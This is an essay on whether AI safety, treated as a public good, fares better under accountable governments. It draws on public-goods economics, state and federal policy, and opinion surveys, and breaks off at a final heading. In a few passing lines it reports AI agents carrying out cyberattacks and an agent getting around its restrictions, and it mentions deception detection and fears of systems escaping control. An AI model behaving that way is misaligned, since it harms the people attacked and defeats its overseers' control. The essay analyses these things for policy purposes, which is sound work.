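# Does AI safety, as a public good, depend on accountable government?

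## The argument and its terms

AI safety consists of the research, standards, testing and enforcement that aim to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including harm their makers did not intend. People benefit from it whether or not they paid for it, so many writers call it a public good. Some conclude that it will develop best under governments that answer to the public. Others reply that elected governments are short-sighted, slow and open to lobbying, and that a central authority that doesn't face elections could do more to keep AI safe.

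The question matters in practice because governments are now deciding how far to regulate, fund or take over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that the US Congress has passed no law broadly regulating AI, and that the heads of several AI companies have instead signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews of their work. California has gone further. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that the state's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, requires developers of large models to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists further recommendations that Newsom released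 on 18 November 2026. They would let the state set safety standards itself, order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. The legislature has not yet acted on them.

The debate also covers public funding and public ownership. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually starts with subsidies, equity stakes and procurement rather than seizure, and that by this measure it has already begun: India pays for computing power for domestic developers, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls for full nationalisation. Thierer (2026), in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*,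 opposes any such move and says that every major technological revolution provokes calls for central management in the name of safety.

### Four premises and a rival

The case for accountable government runs as follows.

1. AI safety is a public good.
2. The public wants it.
3. Governments that depend on the public supply such goods more reliably than governments that do not.
4. They also reveal dangers sooner.

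So AI safety develops better under governments that depend on the public.

This is a reconstruction. Various writers hold parts of it, and holding one premise commits nobody to the next.

One person's use of a public good leaves no less for others, and nobody can practically shut others out. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts public goods with three other kinds. An oil reserve is a private good because its owners can exclude others and its users deplete it. A satellite network is a club good because its owners can exclude people, but one more user leaves no less for the rest. Ocean fish stocks are a common good because they are open to all but can be exhausted. A stable climate and a low risk of world war are public goods, and they are global ones because their benefits cross borders. In the paper's account, AI safety resembles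 these last two because a company bears the full cost of its precautions while the benefit spreads to everyone, including its competitors. Each company and each country therefore has a reason to let others pay. Parts of AI safety may fit the definition to different degrees, but avoiding a worldwide catastrophe fits it closely.

The idea that AI safety is a public good is at least a decade old. AI Impacts (2016) described protection against one danger from superintelligent AI as a "mutual restraint" public good, which countries supply by refraining from something. The best-known statement of the idea came from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Venice, among them the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. Gardels reports in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that they asked states to make frontier developers demonstrate that their systems will not cross agreed red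 lines, to create an international body of safety authorities, and to help finance independent safety research at up to a third of global spending on AI research and development. They addressed states in general, without distinguishing elected governments from others.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in several countries, found strong public support for regulation. Respondents preferred public authority to self-regulation by companies. They also tended to put safety before innovation, though this tendency was weakest in China and India.

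The premise about supply comes mainly from theories in political economy about how many people a leader must keep satisfied to stay in office. It also has a historical version. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), even during the Cold War, Americans largely settled how much risk to accept from safety-critical systems, including nuclear ones, through deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) similarly argues that governments, national laboratories, universities and other publicly accountable institutions should host and maintain AI models themselves.

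A small episode from California shows how a legislature and the press can bring a weakness in the safety system to light. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories whose models they test. CalMatters reported the remark in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, and the governor's expert panel has since recommended that the state consider assigning auditors itself. One episode cannot show that such disclosure happens reliably, or that it would happen with a secret that someone had strong reasons to keep.

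The premises depend on one another. Because safety is a public good, competing companies will supply too little of it and some government has to step in, but an unaccountable government could do so too. Only the claims about supply and disclosure involve accountability, and the claim about supply depends on the claim about demand. A government that depends on voters has reason to give them what they want, and if they want cheap and powerful AI more than they want safety, that dependence works against safety. The link between what voters want and what government does is under strain in American politics in late 2026. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes voters pressing lawmakers to curb AI or slow it down, while the president elected by the same public resists tighter regulation because a slowdown could help Chinese firms. The problem extends beyond the United States.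 Kraus's *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025) points out that the 2025 statement on AI by the leaders of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, never uses the word "safety".

The rival argument is that AI safety is a public good better provided by a government that does not answer to the people. Preventing a rare catastrophe requires sacrifices now, and the benefits may come only after the politicians responsible have left office, so leaders who don't have to win the next election can plan further ahead. AI also develops faster than legislatures act. And if any one developer can release something dangerous, somebody must be able to stop all of them, which requires unified command. Political philosophers call the general view guardianship, or rule by a qualified few who do not answer to those they govern. One version of it in AI circles is based on competence. *Why Should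 I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a forum post, asks why anyone should expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across cognitive tasks, to turn out better in the hands of the US government than in those of the Chinese Communist Party. The post says the Party wins easily if the intelligence of the governing class matters.

Two replies already exist. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, another forum post, attributes the problem to the system of government rather than to Chinese values. It cites Taiwan, which shares much of the mainland's culture but scores far better on liberalism and pluralism. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) doubts that authoritarian states could control AI at all. It argues that AI agents respond to neither threats nor loyalty, which such states usually rely on, and that a regime that bases its legitimacy on economic growth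 is more vulnerable when growth fails.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, judged in November that the prospects for a federal AI law within a few months were grim, though far from zero. They added that the executive branch can move very quickly but is too capricious to trust with averting a catastrophe. That branch is led by an elected president. It can move quickly because few people need to agree, which can be true of a government with or without elections.

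### Accountability and centralisation

Accountability has two parts. A government must explain its acts to voters, a legislature, courts and a free press. The public must also be able to act on a bad explanation, by voting the leaders out, winning a case against them or cutting off their money. The White House accord illustrates the difference, although it applies to companies and not a government. President Trump called it "morally binding", AFP reported. It promises reviews, but it is voluntary, so it gives the public no way to punish a company that ignores them. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over cyberattacks that its AI agents carried out, and a court can impose a penalty.

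Some governments are more accountable than others, and the same government can be far more accountable for its schools than for its secret weapons. A government can also be held accountable only for what it knows. Under California's 2025 law, companies must report an incident only if it involves deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". CalMatters notes that advocates therefore want a lower threshold that would cover this year's hacking by AI agents. The governor's panel proposed wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline for critical incidents instead of 15 days.

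A government is unaccountable if the public at large cannot remove or sanction its leaders. Those leaders may still have to satisfy somebody, such as party colleagues or generals. The term does not describe their competence or intentions.

Centralisation means placing decisions or development in one body, which may or may not answer to the public. Centralisation and accountability can therefore combine in four ways, each with a real example.

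| | One central programme | Several competing developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Accountable government** | The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War | OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors under California law |
| **Unaccountable government** | The Soviet atomic bomb programme | Baidu and its competitors in China, under the Communist Party |

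The Manhattan Project does not fit neatly in its cell. An elected president was in charge, but voters could not judge a programme they had never heard of, so an otherwise accountable government was hardly accountable for this one. The analogy also calls for caution, since Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. It is used here only to show that secrecy and central command can exist under an elected government.

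Comparing competing American companies with a single Chinese state project changes two things at once, the degree of centralisation and the kind of government, so it cannot show which accounts for any difference in safety. Calls to nationalise the American companies favour centralisation under an elected government and do not support rule without elections. The same is true of the remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", quoted in Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares company projects with a national project and an intermediate design, which the United States would run with its allies. It predicts that the allied project would be more secure than a company project but less secure than a national one,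 whose main fault is that other states would fear it.

Others want safety without a single project. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 while making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, supports preparatory government action but warns against any new regulator open to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

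Private laboratories build most frontier models in the United States, but the table does not include them as a kind of government. They answer to investors, customers and the courts, but to voters only through the laws that government passes and enforces. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *AGI and Democracy*, argue that no company board can represent all the people whose lives AGI would change, however public-spirited its charter. Some laboratories have asked members of the public how models should behave. Lazar and Pascal welcome this but deny that it amounts to control, since the company still chooses which questions to ask. Selling shares does not give the public control either, nor would the small non-voting government stakes that Kalash discusses, which would give citizens part of the profits but no say over what a company builds.

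### Three different conclusions

Debates on this subject often run together three conclusions that call for different evidence.

The most modest of the three is that accountable governments do better on average. A reckless democracy or a careful autocracy does not refute it, because it concerns a tendency across many governments and risks. It is also the only one that the four premises support, since "more reliably" and "sooner" are claims about likelihood.

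A much stronger claim is that AI safety is impossible without accountable government. The words "depends on" in the question suggest this reading. A single counterexample would refute it, such as an unaccountable government that kept dangerous AI in check over a long period, or companies that did so with no government behind them. Evidence that accountable governments do better on average, however good, would not prove the stronger claim.

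The remaining conclusion is that the public has a right to decide about AI whatever the results. Lazar and Pascal come close to it. They ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all, and cite human cloning as evidence that societies can slow or stop a technology's development. Even a safe AGI could fail their test if people found it so competent that they handed it the work of governing. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) states the principle using the example of an unaccountable government that promotes its people's welfare better than a democratic one would have. On the view that democracy has value apart from its results, such a government would still be a benign technocracy rather than self-government.

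Comparing safety records can neither establish such a right nor refute it. The right can also conflict with safety, because a public with the right to decide may choose to take the risk. AFP reported that Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force on AI, told the Wall Street Journal that being first in AI would help the government address its dangers "on behalf of the American people". If voters endorse that course, they will have exercised their right, but it will still be uncertain whether the course makes anyone safer.

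## Which parts of AI safety are public goods, and for whom

AI safety includes published research papers, locks on data centres and a world without AI-made pandemics. Only some of these are public goods. Companies will supply what they can charge for, so the argument for government action is strongest for what they can't.

Blomquist and colleagues distinguish the public good from the tools for producing it. The good is a world in which AI systems do no serious harm. The tools include standards, tests, research, trained staff and computing power, and their owners can withhold many of them. International statements often apply the term "public good" to one of the tools. The scientists who met in Venice applied it to safety protocols. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed in September 2024, applied it to scientific understanding of AI, and a Chinese report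 released in Shanghai that July applied it to the ability to govern AI.

### Sorting the parts

| Part | Does one user leave less for others? | Can someone shut others out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided worldwide catastrophe | No | No | Public |
| Published safety research | No | No | Public |
| Incident reports | No | Yes, by keeping them confidential | Public if published, club if only members see them |
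| Test methods | No, though particular test questions wear out | Yes, by keeping them secret | Public if published, club if not |
| Safeguards inside one company's product | No | From the product, yes; from the wider protection, no | Club for customers, public for everyone else |
| Security of model weights | Of the commercial value, yes; of the wider protection, no | From the commercial value, yes; from the wider protection, no | Private for the owner, public for everyone else |
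| Specialists' time and computing power | Yes | Yes | Private |
| The AI industry's reputation | Yes | No | Common |

Preventing a worldwide catastrophe is the clearest example of a public good in AI safety. If safety work stops someone from using an AI model to start a pandemic, it protects even companies that spent nothing on safety and countries with no AI industry.

Published safety research is close to being a public good. When one laboratory uses a method for detecting deception in AI models, others can still use it. A company can keep its findings secret or patent them, but Blomquist and colleagues note that such knowledge tends to spread anyway, partly because AI researchers habitually post their papers publicly. Applying the knowledge takes specialists and computing power, so a small country may be unable to test AI models even with access to all the published research on testing.

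When a company publishes a report on how an AI agent got around its restrictions, everyone who runs similar agents can learn from it. But the company may face bad press and lawsuits, so each company would rather read its competitors' reports than publish its own. Sharing reports confidentially among companies reduces this risk but leaves the public uninformed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference with participants from 11 countries, offers a more hopeful view of sharing. It argues that AI incidents hurt everyone, and compares AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on aviation safety. However, aviation is more strictly regulated than AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, observes that safety-critical industries usually have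 mandatory standards, enforcement and liability rules, and that comparable arrangements for AI are only beginning or do not exist.

Any number of people can use a test method without making it less useful to others. But a developer can spoil a particular set of test questions for everyone by training a model on them, so testers keep some sets secret. Governments have another reason for secrecy when a test measures whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. As Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, such tests involve national-security information that could leak to a foreign partner.

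A seller can charge for safeguards built into its product. A bank buying an AI agent, for example, will pay for one that doesn't leak its customers' data. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) mathematically analyzes a market in which one company supplies a language model to several competing firms. The language model lowers the firms' production costs, but accidents with it cost money. The supplier and its customers can both have a profit motive to invest in safety, though how much they invest depends heavily on the kind of competition they face. People outside the transaction lack a buyer's influence over the seller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of someone whose likeness appears in a fake intimate image. The victim never bought the product and cannot switch to a safer supplier. The report adds that companies have less reason to invest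 when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the owner's safeguards. Guarding them protects the owner's sales and also protects strangers from harm the thief might do. A company has good reason to pay to protect its sales, but much less to pay to protect strangers. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian models a contest in which the attacker gives up if the defender's costs, relative to what the defender stands to lose, are lower than the attacker's costs relative to the prize. A company that counts only its own losses may therefore fail to deter a thief it would have deterred if it had counted everyone's.

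The industry's reputation is a common good because every developer benefits from public trust and any one of them can use it up. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that one developer's carelessness could devastate the industry while its competitors bore most of the cost. The paper suggests that a government mandate might raise AI companies' profits if it prevented an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power station.

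### Safety work that also makes AI more capable

Companies pay readily for safety work that improves their products. A standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model further to give the kind of answers they prefer. The resulting model is better behaved and more useful, so the company earns back some of what it spent.

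The same overlap makes safety harder to share. Blomquist and colleagues call it the "safety-capability paradox". Research meant to make models safer can also make them more powerful, and some safety measures need powerful models to work. For instance, a better understanding of a model's inner workings helps both an overseer and an engineer who wants to build a stronger model. A government that fears its rivals' AI more than it fears AI accidents may therefore keep safety findings to itself.

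Not all safety work has this problem. Blomquist and colleagues list several kinds that add little to a model's abilities:

- tools that detect harmful output
- test protocols
- plans for responding to incidents
- shutdown mechanisms and access controls.

They count research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) and improvements in reliability among the kinds that do. This suggests that the market falls shortest on the other kinds, because a company can sell reliability, but a shutdown mechanism that nobody ever has to use adds little to sales. The other kinds are also safer to share with a rival. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of technical research and found shared protocols and verification (ways to check that the other side is keeping an agreement) especially suitable for cooperation between hostile states.

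The overlap also makes spending on safety hard to measure, because a company can describe ordinary product development as safety research. Blomquist and colleagues ask for measurements that could distinguish the two. They leave open which parts of safety are public goods at the national level and which only at the global level, and whether calling something a global public good has ever made anyone contribute more to it. They think the label could even do harm, by spreading responsibility across the world when a few companies and states create most of the danger, or by discouraging companies from funding research that they would then have to give away. Their research agenda covers funding, verification and fairness to poorer countries, but not whether governments that answer to voters supply safety better than governments that don't.

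### How contributions combine

How much protection the world gets depends on how the efforts of different developers and states combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, challenged the usual assumption that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Varian illustrates the possibilities with a city's defences. If the city has a single wall whose strength depends on the builders' combined work, protection depends on total effort. If attackers can get in wherever the wall is lowest, the builder who did least determines the outcome, making protection a weakest-link good. If the city has several walls and only the highest counts, one good builder is enough, and economists call protection a best-shot good.

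Barrett's *Why cooperate?* (2007) applied the same division to relations between states. A review by Anomaly (2009) gives his examples. Slowing climate change takes the combined efforts of many countries. A missile system that could divert an asteroid would protect everyone even if one country built it alone. Polio disappears only when every country eradicates it, since the virus can spread again from any country that still has it.

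AI safety includes all three kinds of public good. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that common standards for assessing AI need total effort, because developers could otherwise move to wherever the rules are loosest. A breakthrough in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification, would be a best-shot good, because everyone could use the method once someone found it. Basic monitoring is a weakest-link good, since an unsafe model built in one poorly supervised country could endanger people everywhere.

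Hirshleifer showed that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and undersupply best-shot goods more. Someone who slackens on a weakest-link task reduces his own protection, so he gains little by leaving the work to others. With a best-shot good, one contribution is enough, so everyone is tempted to wait for someone else to make it. Harrison and Hirshleifer strongly confirmed this pattern in laboratory experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*.

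Whether this is reassuring about careless developers depends on how alike the participants are. In Varian's model, each participant weighs the value of a working system to them against the cost of their own effort. When all participants are identical, a weakest-link system ends up as reliable as it should be, however many there are. When they differ, the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone. Adding participants then makes the system less reliable, because each newcomer may be the least careful yet. With a total-effort good, new participants help, because one of them may be able to do the work at lower cost.

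Suppose, as an illustration rather than an estimate, that four AI developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster. The probability that all four avoid one is 0.98⁴, or about 92.2 percent, which leaves about a 7.8 percent chance of at least one disaster.

| Change | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| All four developers at 2 percent | 7.8 percent |
| One developer halves its risk to 1 percent | 6.8 percent |
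| One developer eliminates its risk | 5.9 percent |
| One developer's risk rises to 10 percent | 15.3 percent |

One careless developer nearly doubles the danger, while a perfectly careful one removes only about a quarter of it. Each developer's care does some good, as in a total-effort case, whereas in a pure weakest-link case an improvement by one of four equal developers would achieve nothing. Each developer is still tempted to leave the work to the others.

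Real risks may not be independent. Systems built from the same components can fail together, and AI systems that are safe separately may behave dangerously in combination. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a literature review, found that this was the rarest of the themes connecting research on AI safety with research on AI ethics. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points to another problem, the "unilateralist's curse". As the number of developers separately deciding whether something is safe to release grows, so does the chance that one of them will wrongly decide that it is, even if they all mean well.

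The way contributions combine also affects which laws work. If a court makes one party compensate another for every failure, the party that expects compensation has no reason to be careful. In a weakest-link system, its negligence makes everyone less safe. Varian concludes that such systems need a standard of due care, with liability for anyone who falls below it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* likewise finds that a compulsory minimum level of safety raises investment. A government can impose a minimum on domestic developers whether or not it faces elections, but not on developers abroad.

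### One country's share of a worldwide benefit

Even a government that serves its own citizens perfectly may turn down a measure that would benefit the world. Suppose, again for illustration, that a safety measure would cost one country $30 billion and cut expected losses worldwide by $100 billion, with 15 percent of that reduction going to the country itself. The world would gain $70 billion, but the country's citizens would spend $30 billion to save themselves $15 billion, so their government declines. With a 15 percent share, a measure has to save the world nearly seven times its cost before the country benefits from acting alone.

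Other governments make the same calculation, and each hopes that another will pay. Barrett (1999) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, although all do better if everyone cooperates than if no one does. He writes that if the game is played only once, the lack of a central authority is fatal to the common interest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar difficulty for countries that expect safety rules to slow their own AI development while other countries go without such rules.

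A country may gain so much from a public good that it will supply it even if nobody else contributes. The economist Mancur Olson called such beneficiaries a "privileged group". Blomquist and colleagues think that great powers might fill this role in AI safety, for instance by setting standards that mainly serve their own interests but also protect others. They warn that separate action by great powers could also intensify competition between them. The United States has shared safety technology out of self-interest before. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans.

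*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives reason to think the American stake is very large. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when assessing safety policies. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk and how far money could reduce it. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year, and it was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) puts 1 percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion. Jones calls the calculation selfish because it places no value on future generations, and it also places none on foreigners.

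In a third of the simulations, however, the best amount to spend was zero, either because the risk was very small or because money did little to reduce it. Jones does not model other countries, but their carelessness would make American spending less effective, since spending at home cannot make a foreign laboratory safe. In his central case, spending can remove up to half of the risk, and the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If spending could remove only a tenth of the risk, the first dollar would buy about 60 cents' worth, and a government concerned only with its own citizens would spend nothing. National self-interest can justify a great deal of safety work, but it justifies less as more of the danger comes from abroad.

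### What accountability can and cannot correct

Accountability makes a difference when a measure is worth its cost to the citizens but not to their ruler. Suppose the measure in the example cost $10 billion instead of $30 billion. It would save citizens $15 billion, so a government that served them would adopt it. A ruler who could otherwise keep the money, and who felt only a fifth of his people's losses as his own, would value the measure at $3 billion and refuse to spend $10 billion on it. At $30 billion, both governments would refuse. Making the ruler answer to his citizens aligns his interests with theirs, but it doesn't bring the citizens' interests any closer to those of foreigners.

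This weakens the argument for accountable government without refuting it. The argument is that such governments more reliably provide public goods to their own people, but preventing a catastrophe benefits the whole world. The argument can support better protection at home, some of which will also help people elsewhere. It doesn't show that an accountable government will pay for safety that mostly benefits other countries. Governments without elections have no advantage here, since a leader who need not answer to his own people has no more reason to consider losses abroad.

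One reply is that voters care about foreigners. In the $30 billion example, they would only need to count a dollar of foreign losses as about 18 cents of their own for the measure to be worthwhile. An accountable government would then have reason to adopt it. But this concern is an uncertain basis for policy. Barrett argues that protecting human rights is a global public good because people everywhere sympathise with the victims. Anomaly objects that if the harm lies in people's knowledge of the abuses, a government could supply the good more cheaply by covering them up. The same objection applies to AI, because sympathy will not lead voters to prevent foreign harms they never hear about.

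Another reply is that voters can back agreements under which several countries share the cost. If the countries that bear 60 percent of the losses split the $30 billion in proportion to their stakes, the country with a 15 percent share pays $7.5 billion and saves $15 billion, so joining is in its own interest. But it would do better by staying out while the others went ahead, because it would save the $15 billion without paying anything. An agreement therefore needs a way to penalize countries that stay out and to detect members that secretly break it.

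*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes rewarding countries that join an international laboratory. The laboratory would publish its safety findings for everyone, while member states would share ownership of its commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. The inventions would be a club good that helped pay for a public good, the safety findings. An agreement could also penalize countries that don't cooperate. In Anomaly's account of Barrett's book, the Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer succeeded because, once enough countries had signed, it imposed trade sanctions on those that refused to comply. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change bound only 38 wealthy countries, which left more than 150 others free to let those 38 pay.

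*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* finds that researchers largely agree that competition undermines precautions, and disagree mainly about whether anyone can make cooperation credible and enforceable. Cost is likely to matter as much as treaty design. Anomaly notes that the gases covered by the Montreal Protocol had cheap substitutes, whereas replacing fossil fuels was expensive, especially for poor countries. A common format for incident reports would also be cheap, so governments might agree to one. A long halt to frontier development would require voters to give up far more, which would give each country a stronger reason to leave the sacrifice to others.

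## What people say they want from AI policy

The case for accountable government assumes that voters want AI safety enough to give something up for it. Surveys provide strong evidence that voters want AI safety, at least in the United States, but there is much less evidence about what they would give up or which dangers they have in mind.

### A choice experiment in seven countries

In December 2025 the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. People can tell a pollster they favour safety without giving anything up, so the survey used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features.

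Each respondent compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and picked one from each pair. They made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. The survey software combined these features at random, so the safety and innovation proposals were similar on average in every other respect. If people picked the safety proposals more often, the aim must have been the reason.

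People chose proposals aimed at safety roughly 56 percent of the time and proposals with a different aim 44 percent, a gap of about 12 percentage points. This gap understates the preference in a direct contest, because in about 43 percent of the pairs both proposals had the same aim. The figures imply that when the aims differed, people chose safety about 61 percent of the time. They preferred government authority to self-regulation by firms by only about 3 points, and international rules to national ones by the same margin.

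The table gives each country's gaps in percentage points. A minus sign means people preferred the alternative, and an asterisk marks a gap that is not statistically significant.

| | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
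| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.4 | −4.0 |

The Chinese preference for safety has a p-value of 0.072. If Chinese respondents had no preference, a gap at least this large would turn up in about 7 samples out of 100, and researchers usually require fewer than 5. The result meets that threshold without the survey weights, which correct for under-represented groups. The size of the gap matters more than whether it is statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from about zero to 3 points, so the experiment rules out a Chinese preference close to the American one.

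Chinese respondents nevertheless agreed more strongly than anyone else that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale, against 5.4 in the United States. That score deserves less weight than the choices, because Chinese respondents also rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did. Still, someone can want the state to control AI without wanting it to put safety before innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about growth, since both countries have large AI sectors and are at an earlier stage of economic development.

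Lundgren and Tallberg also used the experiment to compare 1,632 respondents they classed as elite, who had high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 who had none of the three. The elite group's preference for safety was about 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over firms was about 8.6 points stronger. This is a problem for supporters of guardianship, because a ruling few would probably come from the group that puts less weight on safety. However, the researchers did not plan the comparison in advance, and part of the gap may reflect where the elite respondents live. The preference for safety is weakest in India and China, where about 48 percent and 35 percent of the samples reported high incomes, against about 13 percent in Germany, Britain and the United States. The respondents classed as elite were also not necessarily AI experts or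 ministers.

About four in ten respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed, so careless answers don't explain the main result. A more serious limit is that the 12-point gap is an average, which could equally come from many people leaning slightly towards safety or a few who insist on it. The experiment also attached no downside to safety, such as higher taxes or slower medical research. Respondents read about job losses, crime prediction and attack drones, but not about an advanced system escaping its developers' control.

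### How American answers change with the question

American pollsters have asked more directly about the trade-off between safety and speed. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80 percent of US adults said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Only 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules, and 11 percent were unsure. The rules had the support of 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans. But the question combined safety with data security, which many people want for its own sake, and it didn't specify which rules the government would maintain.

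A different wording produced a smaller majority. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a poll by a campaign group, offered a choice between more government oversight with slower progress and less oversight with faster progress. Of those polled, 54 percent chose more oversight, 23 percent chose faster progress, and 23 percent were unsure. Some people who would keep "rules" may be less keen on more "government oversight". Still, fewer than a quarter chose speed in either poll.

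Americans have grown more cautious about AI in 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 65 percent of respondents, and 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. By October, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, according to an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

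These majorities persist when pollsters raise President Trump's objection that a slowdown would help China. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026), most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even when told that the United States might lose its lead. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 poll, eight in ten voters favoured careful development and two in ten favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

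CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), however, didn't make people choose, and found that most Americans want to slow AI down and that most also think the United States must develop it faster than China. An agreement under which China slowed down too could satisfy both wishes, but American voters can't get that from their own government alone.

Support for AI regulation held up when people heard the case against it. In the summer of 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland presented opposing arguments to 1,202 adults. Respondents found some merit in the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still backed all five regulatory proposals in the survey, which were then before Congress.

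### Jobs, children, hackers and loss of control

People who ask for safe AI may be thinking of their jobs, their children or a data centre planned nearby. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press for its October poll that he worried most about losing his work to self-driving trucks, though he also mentioned the film *Terminator*. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah whom the AP also interviewed, wanted protection for children, teenagers and privacy.

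According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73 percent of respondents to an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Smaller shares saw a high risk to many jobs (65 percent), of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (62 percent), and of growing economic inequality (54 percent). Human extinction ranked last of the five dangers the article reports, at 33 percent.

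A third of the public sees a high risk of extinction, which is still a large share, and people can want precautions against a disaster even if they think it unlikely. In the October poll, about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, so the answers don't show which goal respondents would put first.

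Few polls focus on the advanced systems that worry safety researchers most. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), which does, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove their systems safe. The institute campaigns for such restrictions, so the exact percentages warrant some caution.

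These different meanings give politicians many ways to respond. A government could pay to retrain workers, or refuse permits for data centres, which 49 percent of Annenberg's respondents opposed in their own area. These might be good policies, but they would not prevent a worldwide catastrophe, and preventing one is the part of AI safety that most clearly counts as a public good.

Some popular measures would directly affect AI safety. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89 percent of respondents supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80 percent would let the federal government block a system that poses a risk. These measures would be useful whether their supporters were thinking of hackers or extinction.

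### Broad support, low priority

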